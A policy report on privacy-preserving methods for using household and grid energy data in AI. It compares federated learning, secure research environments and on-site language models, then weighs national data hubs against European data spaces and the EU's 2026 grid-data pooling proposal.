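In *Initialization Is Critical*, Chen, Farhadi and colleagues (2026) measured the loss with half-hourly data from 30 London homes. Their models used the previous 24 hours of consumption and the weather to predict the next half-hour. They trained the models on readings from July 2013 to mid-January 2014 and tested them on the following month. They compared an LSTM, which reads the past values in order, with a transformer, which considers them all at once.

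| Training method | Mean squared error, LSTM | Mean squared error, transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Standard federated learning | 0.0576 | 0.1016 |
| Improved federated learning | 0.0537 | 0.0744 |
| All readings pooled in one place | 0.0414 | 0.0573 |

Standard federated learning produced a squared error 39% higher than pooled training for the LSTM and 77% higher for the transformer. The improved version reduced the gap to about 30% for both. Squaring magnifies differences, so a 30% gap means the typical error was about 14% larger. The study was small and used a single random starting point. It also reported each model's best result on the test data, so all the errors are probably somewhat too low.

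Averages also hide large differences between homes. In a separate run with ten homes, federated training, compared with pooling, more than doubled the squared error for one home and made almost no difference for another. A company that checked only the average might not notice that its forecasts were poor for some customers.

The improved method passes the model from home to home in a random order before the server averages the results, so each home starts with the model the previous one trained. Training takes longer because the homes have to wait for one another. Each home also receives a model that another home has just changed, which gives more people a chance to look for traces of someone's readings.

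Chen and colleagues also trained the model on readings from five other homes before the federated rounds began. With 15 homes taking part, this cut the transformer's squared error by up to 32% and the LSTM's by up to 6%. Data from a few volunteers can therefore recover some of the lost accuracy, but too much early training made the forecasts worse again.

Results for other kinds of demand are similar. *Federated Learning for Early Prediction of EV Charging Demand* (2026) treated each charging station as a participant and found that accuracy fell moderately for the best neural networks and by a large amount for decision-tree models. In *Optimizing Federated Learning for Scalable Power-demand Forecasting in Microgrids*, Banerjee, Koti and colleagues (2025) trained models on data from 120 commercial customers in three American states. The models forecast demand for more than 30,000 customers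 with up to 91% accuracy.

Part of that success came from grouping similar customers and training a separate model for each group. Forming the groups required customers to upload their average consumption for each day over about nine months. Daily averages hide which hours a building is busy, but they still show which days it is closed. An assessment of a federated system should therefore cover all data that leaves the building, including data sent before training starts.

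### Attacks on federated learning

The returned models can also reveal readings, because each change to a model depends on the data that produced it. In a gradient inversion attack, the server's operator guesses a load curve, calculates the change it would have caused in the model, and adjusts the guess until the calculated change matches the real one.

*TS-Inverse* (Meijer, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested such attacks on forecasting models using four datasets, including half-hourly readings from London smart meters. The attacks reconstructed load data well when a model update came from a single training example. The error grew when the update came from two or four examples, and recurrent models such as LSTMs, which read values in order, were harder to attack.

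These tests favoured the attacker, the server's operator, who knew the model and its training settings, had similar data from elsewhere and saw each home's change to the model after a single training step. In most real systems, homes would train for several steps before sending an update, which makes reconstructing their data harder.

It is less clear than it was a few years ago how well federated learning protects household data. *Evaluating Gradient Inversion Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (Huang, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) found that some attacks relied on strong assumptions and that a combination of defences could weaken them with little loss of accuracy. *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* (Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, September 2026) describes an attack that recovered nearly all the images in batches of up to 128 by observing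 one round of training, without tampering with it. Large batches are therefore no longer a safe defence on their own, although the attack was tested on images and tables, not load curves, and meter data may be harder to recover.

Secure aggregation is a stronger defence because the server can recover only the sum of the changes. Suppose two homes have the values 5 and 3 to send, and share a secret random number, say 40. One adds it and sends 45, and the other subtracts it and sends −37. The server can add these to get 8, but neither number reveals what a home contributed. With thousands of homes, every pair can do the same.

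Even with secure aggregation, someone may still be able to infer something about an unusual home from the finished model. Adding differential privacy limits this risk but further reduces accuracy. If a seller says only that "the data never leaves the home", buyers know where the readings are stored but cannot judge how private the system is.

### Secure research environments

Some research needs real, detailed records that link a household's energy use to its occupants and building. Approved researchers can analyse these records inside a secure research environment. The environment limits who can use the data and on which computers, but leaves the readings unchanged, so the analysis loses no accuracy.

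The Smart Energy Research Lab (SERL), run by University College London with the universities of Oxford and Exeter, collects half-hourly and daily electricity and gas readings from households that have agreed to take part. According to SERL (2025), it recruited 13,300 households in Great Britain between 2019 and 2021 by writing to randomly chosen addresses with smart meters. It adds weather data, the building's energy rating and, where households completed one, a survey about the home and its residents. Once a year, it reminds participants that it is using their data and how they can withdraw.

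SERL follows the Five Safes, a set of principles that several British data services use:

- **People:** every researcher takes a course on data protection, passes a test and obtains official accreditation, which lasts five years.
- **Projects:** a university ethics committee and SERL's own governance board must approve the research.
- **Settings:** researchers connect from a secure booth or from an approved office computer with a wired connection, and nobody can download the data.
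- **Data:** codes replace names and addresses.
- **Outputs:** researchers have to request the release of their results, which must meet rules designed to stop anyone identifying a household.

A senior officer at the researcher's institution must also sign a legal agreement. These controls matter because the coded records would be fairly easy to trace to individual households. The records include the small area in which each home lies and details of the building and its residents, and the re-identification experiments described earlier needed much less information.

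The main drawback is the wait for access. SERL advises newcomers to allow at least three months for training, ethics approval and the project application. The UK Data Service's *Apply to access Smart Energy Research Lab Data* gives three to four months from the day a researcher submits a complete application, so the full wait may be longer. Companies cannot apply on their own and have to work with a British university. Enlit's early count was 50 researchers with access, which is small for a national resource. Researchers have still produced useful work under these restrictions, including a 2026 study, listed in SERL's *key documents*, of typical household demand profiles and what explains them.

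SERL offers two easier routes for people who don't need individual records. Anyone who registers and accepts a simple licence can use its aggregated statistics, which run to more than two million rows. In October 2025, University College London began a project that uses AI to generate synthetic SERL data, which many more researchers could use.

California's CPUC ordered utilities to give personal energy data to qualified university researchers who sign a non-disclosure agreement, obtain ethics approval and accept liability for breaches. These researchers receive a copy of the data, so protection depends on how well each university looks after it. Researchers using SERL's system can still misuse the data they see on screen, but they don't hold a copy that could be lost.

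Trained AI models are harder to check before release from a secure environment than statistical tables are. Staff can check whether an average covers enough homes, but they cannot tell by reading a neural network's parameters whether it has memorised a particular household's data. A researcher who wants to take a model out may therefore have to run membership tests on it first, or train it with differential privacy. Otherwise the model has to stay inside the environment, where a grid operator cannot use it.

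### Processing data on site

A utility can use a language model on its meter data without sending that data to the model's owner by running an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, on its own computers. Martín-Abellán and Kröll (2026) built a system of this kind, called OpenMeter, and describe it in *Enabling Privacy-Preserving Natural Language Access to Industrial Smart Meter Data*.

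An employee types a question, such as which meters have stopped sending data. One copy of the language model plans the analysis and selects the relevant technical rules. A second writes a database query and corrects it if the database returns an error. A third explains the query's result in plain language. All of this can run inside the utility, so it also suits grid data that operators must keep confidential.

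Martín-Abellán and Kröll tested OpenMeter on about 7.5 million rows of real measurements from one industrial company. A local model with 9 billion parameters, running on a single graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory, answered 42.4% of 49 test questions correctly. A cloud model with 397 billion parameters answered 54.7% correctly, using data the researchers had anonymised before sending. The local system typically took about three minutes per question, and the best cloud version took about 28 seconds.

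Keeping the data on site therefore lowered accuracy by about 12 percentage points, but even the cloud model was wrong nearly half the time. The automatic scoring was somewhat too strict, since human experts accepted some answers it rejected. The researchers used models released in February 2026, so newer ones may do better. Wrong answers are still the main danger, because a query can run without an error and return a believable number for the wrong meters, and an employee who cannot read database code may not notice.

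Local processing protects data from outside companies but not from the utility's own staff, who can ask OpenMeter about any meter in the database. Processing data inside the home protects it further. For example, a car charger can read the meter, choose the cheapest hours and send the aggregator only its charging plan. The aggregator learns when the car is plugged in but never receives the ten-second readings that would reveal when the family cooks. The household still has to trust the charger's software.

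### Which method suits which task

| Task | Most suitable method | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing monthly energy use by area | Aggregation threshold | Someone can subtract overlapping totals |
| Publishing frequent statistics for a city or region | Differential privacy | The privacy budget runs out |
| Developing and testing software | Synthetic data | Rare homes may be missing, or copied too closely |
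| Training a forecasting model on readings held in many places | Federated learning with secure aggregation | Lower accuracy, especially for unusual homes |
| Studying how income, buildings and energy use are related | Secure research environment | Months of waiting and little access for companies |
| Letting a utility's staff question its own data | Local processing | Smaller models make more mistakes |

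Many projects will need more than one method. Chandra and Navneet (2025) make this point about privacy technology in general in *Policy-Driven AI in Dataspaces*. A researcher could write a program using synthetic data while waiting for accreditation, then run it on real records in a secure environment and publish the results as totals with added noise. Each method would be used at a stage where the others are weak or slow.

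Federated learning is the method companies are most likely to choose unnecessarily. If a distribution operator or national data hub already holds every half-hourly reading, keeping copies in homes does not protect households from that organisation, and training on the central data in a secure environment would be simpler and more accurate. Federated learning is more useful when nobody has yet collected the data, as with ten-second readings from home devices, or when several suppliers want a shared model but are not allowed to show one another their customers' records.

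## Choosing between central data hubs and data spaces

A company that has permission to use data still has to get it from whoever holds it. In the EU, a firm that schedules car charging has to work out how to do this separately in every country. In The EU Energy Projects Podcast's *INSIEME* (2025), Georg Hartner, who represents the EU-funded project INSIEME, blamed EU law. He said the law states in a few sentences what countries must achieve but gives little guidance on how, so each country has built a different system.

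| Country | How an outside company gets a customer's meter data |
|---|---|
| Austria | The customer consents on the distribution operator's portal, under one national process |
| Spain | Through Datadis, a shared service that handles consent |
| France | Through Data Connect, run by the distribution operator Enedis |
| Denmark | Through Eloverblik, run by the transmission operator Energinet |

These systems differ in their processes, their data formats, how detailed the readings are and how soon they become available. Grid operators also need to know who is requesting data. According to Hartner, some service companies have had to set up a new company in a second country just so that grid operators there could identify them.

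Governments can reduce this work with a central national data hub. They can also support a data space, in which holders keep their data and exchange it under common technical and legal rules. A hub connects companies within one country, while a data space can also connect countries, so the two overlap less than they seem to.

### How a national hub works

Denmark's DataHub, which Energinet opened in 2013, passes meter readings from distribution operators to suppliers. When a household switches supplier, the new supplier gets the data from the hub instead of from the distribution operator. An aggregator can collect a household's readings through Eloverblik once the household has authorised it online.

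A hub reduces duplicated work. Suppose a country has 40 distribution operators and 50 companies that need meter data. Connecting every company to every operator would require 2,000 connections, while a hub would require only 90, one for each operator and one for each company. The hub also gives everyone the same version of each reading, which helps when a supplier and an aggregator disagree about how much electricity a customer used.

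A government can also make the use of a hub compulsory, so that it has users from its first day. Norway's Elhub, owned by the transmission operator Statnett, opened in February 2019 for a market of about 3 million meters, and suppliers and distribution operators had to use it. But building a hub can be slow, and Norway had planned to open Elhub in 2017. Companies pay for a hub through fees, which their customers ultimately cover.

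The main drawback of a central hub is that it stores so much data in one place. Three million meters that record every 15 minutes produce about 105 billion readings a year. With all of them in one hub, a breach could expose a whole country's households, and an outage could interrupt services everywhere. Hubs also work best with a few standard kinds of data. A meter does not record whether a car is plugged in or when its owner needs it, so a charging company has to get that information elsewhere.

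A national hub also covers only one country. Even if all 27 EU countries had excellent hubs, the 50 companies in the example would need 1,350 connections to operate in every country.

### One exchange through a data space

According to *Navigating the Data Space Landscape* (Marojevikj and Stojanov, 2025), computer scientists proposed data spaces about 20 years ago as an alternative to separate agreements between pairs of organisations. Participants can arrange their databases differently, but they need a shared vocabulary to interpret each other's data. Each participant uses a connector, a program for finding data, agreeing on the terms and managing the transfer.

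*Agentic Orchestration of EDC Data Space Retrieval* (Grunewald, Gentzen and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps of a data exchange. Suppose an Austrian company wants a year of hourly load data from 200 Spanish substations to train a forecasting model.

1. An organisation that all participants trust checks the Austrian company and signs digital credentials stating, for example, which country it is in and what type of organisation it is.
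2. The company's connector presents proof of membership and asks the Spanish operator's connector for its catalogue. The catalogue describes each dataset and the conditions for using it.
3. The company's connector requests a contract for the substation loads. The operator has written its conditions in a language that software can read. They might require the recipient to be in the EU, charge EUR 500 and allow the data to be used only for training. The operator's connector checks the credentials and accepts or refuses.
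4. The data travels from the operator's system to the company's without passing through a central store.
5. A clearing house logs the negotiation and the transfer, so there is a record if the two sides later disagree.

If the company wanted household readings, it would also need the customers' permission, as described earlier.

The operator can set different terms for each recipient, which gives it more control than posting the file on a website would. It loses much of that control at step 4, because a connector can block a transfer but can't stop someone at the receiving company from copying the file and using it for another purpose. The contract and the log help the operator prove a breach after it happens but don't prevent it.

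Operators can avoid this risk by keeping the data and sending only answers to queries. *A Service Architecture for Dataspaces* (2025) describes a prototype that lets a company send inputs through a connector to a provider's program and receive the result. A charging company could use this method to ask how much spare capacity a transformer will have at 22:00 without seeing any connected customer's load.

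Grunewald and colleagues write that data spaces still require programmers to code the contract negotiation by hand for each provider's access policy, and that people without specialist knowledge find it extremely difficult to take part. They built a set of AI agents to do this work. The user types a request in ordinary language, one agent searches the catalogues and negotiates the contract, and another checks the result against the provider's conditions.

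The researchers tested the agents on a small data space with three providers and 30 datasets. Some datasets deliberately contained the right data but had conditions the user could not meet. The agents completed 89% of the tasks in 600 runs and never broke a provider's conditions. They succeeded in up to 98% of runs when the request used technical language, but in 72% when it was casual and vague. In a separate set of 600 runs on geographic restrictions, the system blocked every unauthorised request and delivered the data to 86% of eligible users.

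These results suggest that AI could remove much of the specialist work. The safety result is also fairly convincing, because the providers' connectors checked the signed credentials themselves instead of relying on the agents' judgement. But the data included a standard set of images for testing machine learning, and everything ran on one local system. Real energy companies would have less consistent catalogues and more complicated contracts.

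### The design of the European energy data space

The EU plans to link national systems through a Common European Energy Data Space. *Blueprint of the Common European Energy Data Space* (Dognini, Monti and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a federation in which existing data spaces keep their own organisation but agree on rules for working together. Version 3.0 of the blueprint keeps the aim of connecting older systems to federated data spaces instead of replacing them.

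Under the blueprint, the federation would grow in three stages. A data space starts as a closed group, then admits outside participants who accept its rules, and finally connects to other data spaces with compatible rules. Individual users can still take part directly, in roles already established in the European electricity market.

Data spaces have to be compatible in three ways. Technical compatibility means that one system can receive what another sends. Semantic compatibility means that both interpret the data in the same way. Suppose one country labels a 15-minute reading with the time it starts and another with the time it ends. The files would transfer, but a model trained on both would place one country's evening peak 15 minutes too late. Compatible governance means that participants accept one another's rules, for example on who may join and how participants prove their identity.

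Dognini and colleagues chose five uses to guide the design:

- sharing locally generated electricity within an energy community, a group of households and businesses that produce and use power together
- managing energy in homes and selling their combined flexibility
- coordinating transmission and distribution operators' use of flexible demand
- planning car charging and letting drivers use different charging networks
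- maintaining wind and solar plants and connecting them to the grid

Most of these need data that a meter hub does not hold, such as the state of a battery, a driver's plans or the condition of a turbine. The need for such data is a better argument for a data space than the transfer of ordinary meter readings, which hubs already handle well.

The choice of a federation is also political. Hartner said the EU cannot interfere with how member states manage energy data, and that services in countries such as Austria, whose system dates from 2012, already depend on existing arrangements. *Interoperability Framework in Energy Data Spaces* likewise recommends building on regulators' and industry associations' existing standards and procedures.

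### What the pilots have tested

Five projects funded by Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme, developed the technology. Of these, EDDIE addressed the smart-charging company's problem most directly, by building open-source software that connects to different national systems and presents their data in a single format. It aimed to cut integration costs because, according to CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, companies were tied to national practices. According to the same database, EDDIE's components are live and have given energy communities in Austria, Italy and France access to near-real-time data.

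By December 2023, Enershare had built two connectors and an identity service and prepared seven pilots covering 12 uses, according to CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 1*. Enershare's services included detecting faults in wind turbines and estimating how much demand water heaters could shift. OMEGA-X reports nine pilot sites in six countries, 14 data providers, more than 40 datasets and more than 34 services, at least ten of them new. Marojevikj and Stojanov describe both projects as notable testbeds for exchange between data spaces.

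Data Cellar focused on energy communities. Enlit's *Unlocking the power of data for the energy transition* presents the project's pilots as proof of the benefits of sharing data, but it is a promotional article published before the project's final event. The fifth project, Synergies, set out to build a reference version of an energy data space that includes consumers.

The projects have shown that the technology can work across organisations and borders. But their figures count datasets, sites and services, which a research grant can pay for. These counts are little evidence of whether the services have regular customers, whether companies would keep using them after the grant ended, or whether a connector costs less than building a direct connection.

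### What INSIEME has delivered

INSIEME, which runs from April 2025 to March 2028, is supposed to turn these pilots into a working system. INSIEME's *Energy Data Interop* (2025) lists 54 partners and a budget of EUR 16 million, half of it from the EU. That is about EUR 300,000 per partner over three years, enough for trials and shared software but probably not for running a permanent European service.

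The project covers seven kinds of use, including energy sharing, grid flexibility and electric vehicles. One trial involves an Austrian furniture maker with a 3-megawatt solar plant on its roofs. The plant may send only 250 kilowatts to the grid, about 8% of its capacity, because it shares a congested cable with a hydropower plant. The grid operator can't tell either plant when the cable has room, so the solar plant has to waste power even when the hydropower plant produces little.

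INSIEME proposes that the operator send the solar plant a limit that changes with conditions on the cable. If the connection fails, the plant would return to a safe default limit. The problem is real and solving it would have a measurable benefit, but the operator and the two plants could also solve it with a private connection. The case for a data space depends on whether other operators can reuse the solution cheaply.

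INSIEME planned to deploy its first solutions in early 2026. In June 2026 the European Commission said that the project was deploying data-space technology in 16 member states. Neither the Commission's statement nor Hartner's account reports how many companies regularly use the technology or how much they have saved, so the evidence so far doesn't show whether the deployment has succeeded.

The completion date is also unclear. Fraunhofer, a German research organisation, says INSIEME will deliver a fully operational data space, which would mean by March 2028, but Hartner gave 2030 as the target. He added that the Commission and industry still had to decide which tasks belong to regulated grid operators, and that there would be costs and risks, especially at the start.

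*Simpl-Open & Common European Energy Data Space* (Gammarota, 2025) reports on a workshop that assessed how the data space could use Simpl-Open, the EU's software for data spaces. Participants found that some countries were much further ahead than others and named secure identification across borders as a key challenge.

### The EU's plan for cross-border exchange

In its Roadmap of June 2026, the Commission promises an EU framework for exchanging energy data across borders. It is due to assess the options in 2026 and start development in 2027. This timetable is more cautious than the one in an earlier draft. *EU energy data space and AI tools set out in digitalization roadmap* (de Briant and Newman, 2026) reported in March that, under that draft, the energy data space was expected to be in place early in 2027.

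The framework would provide common interfaces, harmonised rules and shared services for establishing trust. It would use the planned European Business Wallets, which would let a company prove its identity electronically. Hartner described how this could remove the need to found a company in each country. An Austrian firm would present a credential linked to the Austrian company register, and a Danish grid operator could check that the firm exists and that the applicant is authorised to act for it.

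The Commission also wants to coordinate the development of national data hubs that can work together for services such as smart charging, so it is pursuing both hubs and data spaces. A charging company would connect to a common European interface, and each country's hub or other system would supply data to that interface. The 50 companies and 27 countries in the earlier example would then need 77 connections instead of 1,350.

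Someone would still have to maintain the link between each national system and the common interface. If Spain changed its data format, the operator of the Spanish link would update it once, instead of 50 companies each updating their own software. This would save work overall but move the cost from the companies that benefit to the operator, so countries need a rule for sharing that cost.

The framework is also meant to support AI training, for which the Commission has proposed separate incentives for grid operators to pool their data. However, a framework designed for charging services may not suit AI training. A charging service needs a few readings from one home, quickly and reliably, while training a model requires years of data from many places, but a week's delay is usually acceptable.

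### Data sharing in Britain and India

Great Britain is building a Data Sharing Infrastructure that resembles a data space. Each organisation prepares its own data in a standard form, proves its identity under common rules and sends the data directly to others. The idea came from a government-backed taskforce, which recommended a "digital spine" for the energy system in 2022. The National Energy System Operator (NESO), which runs Britain's transmission system, then led a pilot, and Ofgem chose it as the interim coordinator in 2025.

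The British project began with data that network companies need from one another for planning. This was a sensible start because there are few participants, the regulator oversees them and the data is mostly not personal. For household readings, Britain instead plans to use the half-hourly repository described earlier, which is closer to a hub, so the country will have both designs.

India's Ministry of Power announced the India Energy Stack in mid-2025. It would give customers, equipment and transactions unique identification numbers and provide common interfaces for sharing data with the customer's consent. India has used a similar approach for digital identity and payments, where public bodies provide shared infrastructure and companies use it to build services. The ministry planned a 12-month trial, ending around mid-2026, with electricity distributors in Delhi, Mumbai and Gujarat.

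A common identification system could help India more than it would help a country with an established hub, because India's customer records are split among dozens of distributors. It also creates a privacy risk, since using the same number for a customer in every database makes it easier to combine their data. The British and Indian projects are both too new to show whether sharing data this way leads to more use of AI.

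### Are data spaces worth the cost?

Supporters of data spaces argue that companies are more willing to share data if they keep control of it. ENTSO-E makes this case for the transmission operators in *Data spaces in the energy sector enabling the green energy transition* (2024) and expects new services to follow. A data space also limits the harm from a single breach, because the data is not all kept in one store. It can include companies that no electricity regulator could order to join a hub, such as carmakers.

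The cost of a data space is easy to underestimate because it is spread across many participants. Every data holder needs a connector, staff to run it, a catalogue and written conditions for each dataset. Jamasb, Llorca and colleagues (2025), in *Cost Allocation in Energy Data Spaces*, note that researchers have mostly studied the technology and neglected who pays. They recommend a single coordinating body and, by default, dividing the cost in proportion to a measure such as each participant's use of the system. If the system cost EUR 10 million a year, a company responsible for 2% of its use would pay EUR 200,000. That could deter a small newcomer, so they also propose incentives for companies that join early and contribute data.

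A data space can also be less reliable than a hub. Suppose a forecast needs fresh data from 20 operators and each operator's connector works 99% of the time. If failures are independent, all 20 work at once only about 82% of the time. A hub that works 99% of the time would provide complete data more often, though its failures would affect every user at once. Companies that use a data space for grid operations therefore need forecasts that still work when some data is missing.

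Data spaces might also strengthen the largest companies. Marojevikj and Stojanov list fair competition among the design principles, so that newcomers can compete on quality instead of the amount of data they have. But Giovannetti (2026), in *Energy Data Spaces and Market Power*, warns that a supplier with more data can offer better-tailored tariffs, which keep its customers from leaving and bring it still more data. He gives the example of Octopus Energy, a British supplier that presented half-hourly readings as the environmentally friendly choice and warned customers that less frequent readings would limit the services they could get.

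Giovannetti gives this warning even though he supports energy data spaces and worked on EDDIE. He bases it on economic reasoning rather than measurements of how data spaces have affected competition. The same danger exists with a hub, because suppliers receive their own customers' readings either way. He recommends that regulators require dominant companies to give newcomers access on fair terms, which would help under both designs.

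The lack of evidence is a more serious problem. In *The Common European Energy Data Space and the Energy Networks*, Davi-Arderius, Giovannetti and colleagues (2026) find the recent projects promising but concede that there are still too few empirical studies of what real energy data spaces achieve, and they call such studies essential for building these systems on a large scale. Their concession is more credible because their acknowledgements record funding from both INSIEME and EDDIE, which gave them an incentive to present the results favourably.

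Hartner responded to doubts about the data space's usefulness by saying that common systems need time. He compared it to the programming language Java, which was promoted in 1995 as a way to write a program once and run it on any computer. At first, developers had to fix their programs on every computer, but manufacturers gradually designed their systems to work with Java. Hartner expects national data systems to move towards the European design in the same way.

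The comparison explains why early pilots might look disappointing even if the idea is sound. But it could excuse any weak result, since supporters can always say more time is needed. Many common standards never attracted enough users to make others adapt. The argument would be more convincing if INSIEME said what level of use, by what date, it would count as failure.

For now, a hub is the better choice for ordinary meter data within one country. Every supplier needs the same readings in the same form, the law can require everyone to take part, and suppliers can't delay billing while connectors negotiate access to the data. Central data is also well suited to training a model on a whole country's consumption, if the law allows this use. A small country with a few distribution operators has especially little to gain from a data space, which is more complicated.

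A data space is a better choice when the data belongs to companies in different industries or countries and none of them would agree to let another company or a central body hold it. Smart charging across Europe is one example, since it combines readings from national hubs with data from carmakers and charging companies. A country that already has a hub can take part by connecting it to the European system rather than replacing it.

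INSIEME could test the value of the common system before the EU commits to a larger one. It could ask ten charging companies to enter three new countries, with five using the common interface and five connecting to each national system directly. The most useful results would be the cost, the number of days until the first reading arrived, and how many companies still used the connection a year later.

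## Pooling grid operators' data to train AI models

Hubs and data spaces let grid operators exchange data but don't give them an incentive to do so. Sharing matters more for AI training than for most other uses, because one operator's records often contain few examples of the events a model has to recognise, such as a transformer failure or an overloaded line. Data pooling, which combines data from several holders for a shared purpose, could provide more examples. The EU wants its operators to pool grid data to train foundation models, which are large AI models trained on broad data and then adapted to many tasks.

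### Why operators withhold grid data

Security is the hardest objection to answer. In 2014 the *Wall Street Journal* reported on a US government analysis which found that losing nine particular substations, out of about 55,000, could black out the whole country on a hot summer day. Substations are in plain view, but an attacker would need network layouts and power flows to identify those nine. Pooling increases the risk because one intruder could reach many operators' records. Datasets that reveal little separately can also be dangerous together. For example, someone with both a network map and hourly loads can look for the line whose failure would overload its neighbours.

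Grid data also contains commercially sensitive information about other companies. The load on a steelworks' cable shows when its furnaces run, and news of a power plant's outage can move wholesale prices. EU law requires network operators to keep such information confidential, so an operator that shares too much can break the law.

Liability also deters operators from sharing data, since those that share none avoid disputes over faulty records. For example, a model trained on one operator's faulty records might recommend a switching action that cuts power to a factory in another country. The factory could then blame the operator that supplied the records, the model's developer or the operator that followed the recommendation.

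Companies also worry about competition law, because exchanging sensitive information can count as an illegal agreement. Two distribution operators with separate local monopolies run little risk if they pool transformer records. The risk grows if power producers or equipment makers join and can see their rivals' output or prices. Fraunhofer ISST, a German research institute, quotes a recommendation that the EU protect AI models built on shared industrial data, including models for grids, from antitrust enforcement. The Commission has so far offered only informal guidance to companies that ask.

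Even an operator with no such worries has little to gain from pooling its data. It has to pay staff to extract, correct and anonymise its records, while most of the benefit goes to developers and other operators.

Florence School of Regulation's *Energy Data for AI Models*, based on research funded by the European Commission, finds that AI developers have few legal routes to energy data. The EU's Data Act gives people access to data from connected products they use, but this excludes much of the data a grid model needs. The AI Act sets standards for training data but gives no one a right to obtain it. Some market and plant data is public but scattered across many platforms.

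### Open or closed by default

Great Britain and the United States start from opposite assumptions about energy data. In 2019 a government-backed taskforce recommended that British energy data be "presumed open", and Ofgem later wrote the principle into its rules for network companies. A company must check each dataset for risks to privacy, security, commercial interests and consumers, and publish it if there are none. If it finds a risk, it is supposed to remove or blur only the sensitive part, for example by deleting a military site from a table of substation loads.

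In the United States, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) restricts access to "critical energy infrastructure information". This covers detailed engineering or design information that could help someone plan an attack, but not the general location of equipment. FERC introduced the restrictions after the attacks of September 2001, and Congress strengthened them in 2015. Researchers who want the power-flow models that transmission companies file with FERC must prove their identity, explain why they need the data and sign a non-disclosure agreement.

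Under the British rule, a company must justify withholding its data, whereas the American rule requires researchers to justify their access. That can be a problem for an AI developer, who can't always explain the need for data while still exploring which data might be useful. A non-disclosure agreement may also prevent the developer from releasing a model trained on the data. But British companies decide whether their own data is too sensitive to publish, and they would bear the cost of publishing it, so they have a reason to be cautious.

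The two rules cover slightly different data. FERC's rule applies to information that FERC holds, and several American states require utilities to publish maps of spare grid capacity. For AI training, a sensible arrangement would combine the two approaches by making equipment types and old local loads open by default and restricting detailed transmission models to a secure environment.

### The duty to exchange grid data

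On 17 July 2026 the European Commission proposed a regulation, COM(2026) 600, that would amend the EU's electricity market rules. Most of it concerns network charges, taxes and smart meters, but paragraphs 4 and 5 of a new Article 18a cover grid data.

Paragraph 4 would require transmission and distribution operators to manage and exchange grid data so that they can develop and use smart grids, and to make agreements with one another for this purpose. An introductory clause lists many examples of this data, from network layout to maintenance records and forecasts. Operators could share personal data only when anonymised data is not sufficient.

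The duty has no deadline or minimum dataset, so two operators could comply with a narrow agreement on a few shared substations. The Commission describes the duty as a more practical version of existing duties to cooperate. Operators owe the duty to each other, so it gives an AI company or a university no right to any data.

### The voluntary framework for reuse

Paragraph 5 deals with reuse for research and innovation. Operators would have to establish a secure framework for exchanging data within about a year of the law's entry into force, but each could decide whether to take part. The framework would have to serve a public-interest purpose, namely to develop, test and deploy technology for running the grid. The procedure has five steps:

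1. ENTSO-E and the EU DSO Entity, the official body for Europe's distribution operators, draft the rules together with operators that want to join. The rules must cover membership, decision-making, intellectual property, legal compliance, cybersecurity, maintenance of the finished tools and methods for testing them.
2. They send the draft to the Commission, which has six months to deliver an opinion. If the draft involves personal data, the Commission must consult the EDPS, the data protection supervisor for EU institutions.
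3. The two bodies and the operators must take "utmost account" of the opinion and report how they did so, but the Commission has no veto.
4. The operators start the framework.
5. The Commission can later adopt binding rules on data formats, secure processing, liability and cybersecurity under Article 61(5b). Every operator in the framework would have to follow them.

The timetable is tight. If the law took effect in mid-June 2027, the framework would be due on 1 July 2028. The Commission would have up to six months to give its opinion, so the drafters would have to finish by the end of 2027 to be sure of receiving it before the deadline. The proposal's financial annex contradicts this by giving the Commission only three months.

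Any European grid operator could request the tools that the framework produces, even if it had contributed no data. This would help small distribution companies that could never train a model themselves, but it would also weaken the incentive to contribute data.

The framework might not solve the privacy problem either. The Commission wants it to provide a legal basis for reusing grid data, but an operator that joins by choice is not clearly legally obliged to process personal data. Such an operator might therefore need another lawful basis under the GDPR, such as a public task. The simplest solution is to keep personal data out of the pool, which should be possible for most grid data.

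Florence School of Regulation's *A framework for electricity grid data exchange and reuse* raises five practical questions about the framework. The table compares them with the text of the proposal.

| Question | What the proposal settles | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Who takes part? | Operators may join, and must cooperate with European research organisations and technology companies | Which of these outsiders may see the original data |
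| Who pays? | Nothing specific to the framework | Whether operators can pass the cost on to their customers |
| Who owns the models? | Every European operator may request the tools | Who holds the rights, and whether users pay |
| Who is liable for harm? | The Commission may set liability requirements later | Who is responsible until then |
| What should the Commission's binding rules contain? | A list of topics, such as data formats and incident reports | How strict the rules will be and when they will apply |

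Cost and liability are the most urgent questions, because an operator has to answer both before signing anything. It would also have to join without knowing what binding rules the Commission might adopt later.

### A proposal without an impact assessment

The Commission normally estimates the costs and benefits of a major law before proposing it. Here it skipped the impact assessment and a dedicated consultation, citing the energy crisis that followed the closure of the Strait of Hormuz, and instead published a staff document with the available evidence. Urgency is a reasonable argument for quick tax changes but a weak one for a data framework that is unlikely to start before 2028.

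As a result, there is no published estimate of what it would cost operators to prepare their data or how much better models trained on the pooled data would be. The Commission based its Roadmap partly on the earlier consultation, in which about 60% of participants supported using foundation models in energy. That figure includes the 45% who wanted caution, leaving about 15% in favour without reservations.

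The proposal needs approval from the European Parliament and the Council. At a meeting in Luxembourg on 29 October, energy ministers debated its rules on network charges, according to the Council of the EU's *Transport, Telecommunications and Energy Council (Energy)* (2026). EU DSO Entity's *Energy Package II* lists final adoption as expected in the first half of 2027.

The political dispute is mostly about parts of the proposal other than the data provisions. Euronews' *EU countries push back against Brussels power tariff rules* (2026) reported national governments' resistance in September. Sveriges riksdag's *Näringsutskottet delvis kritiskt mot EU-förslag om att framtidssäkra elräkningar i unionen* (2026) says a Swedish parliamentary committee concluded that the proposal intrudes on national powers because of its rules on network charges and taxes. The dispute could still affect the data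 provisions if it delays the whole law, or if negotiators cut the law down to reach a deal.

Operators disagree about how much the proposal should cover. In ENTSO-E's *Future proof power grids, future proof bills* (2026), the transmission operators ask for four changes, none of them about data sharing. *The EU Commission's Proposal for Future-Proof Electricity Bills* (2026), by ENTSO-E member Amprion, is more critical. It calls for a full impact assessment and argues that the law should not cover data on critical grid situations, in order to protect infrastructure and business secrets. Germany's four transmission operators had already requested an assessment in their *Preliminary assessment of leaked proposal*, though mainly because of the draft's plans to compare operators' efficiency.

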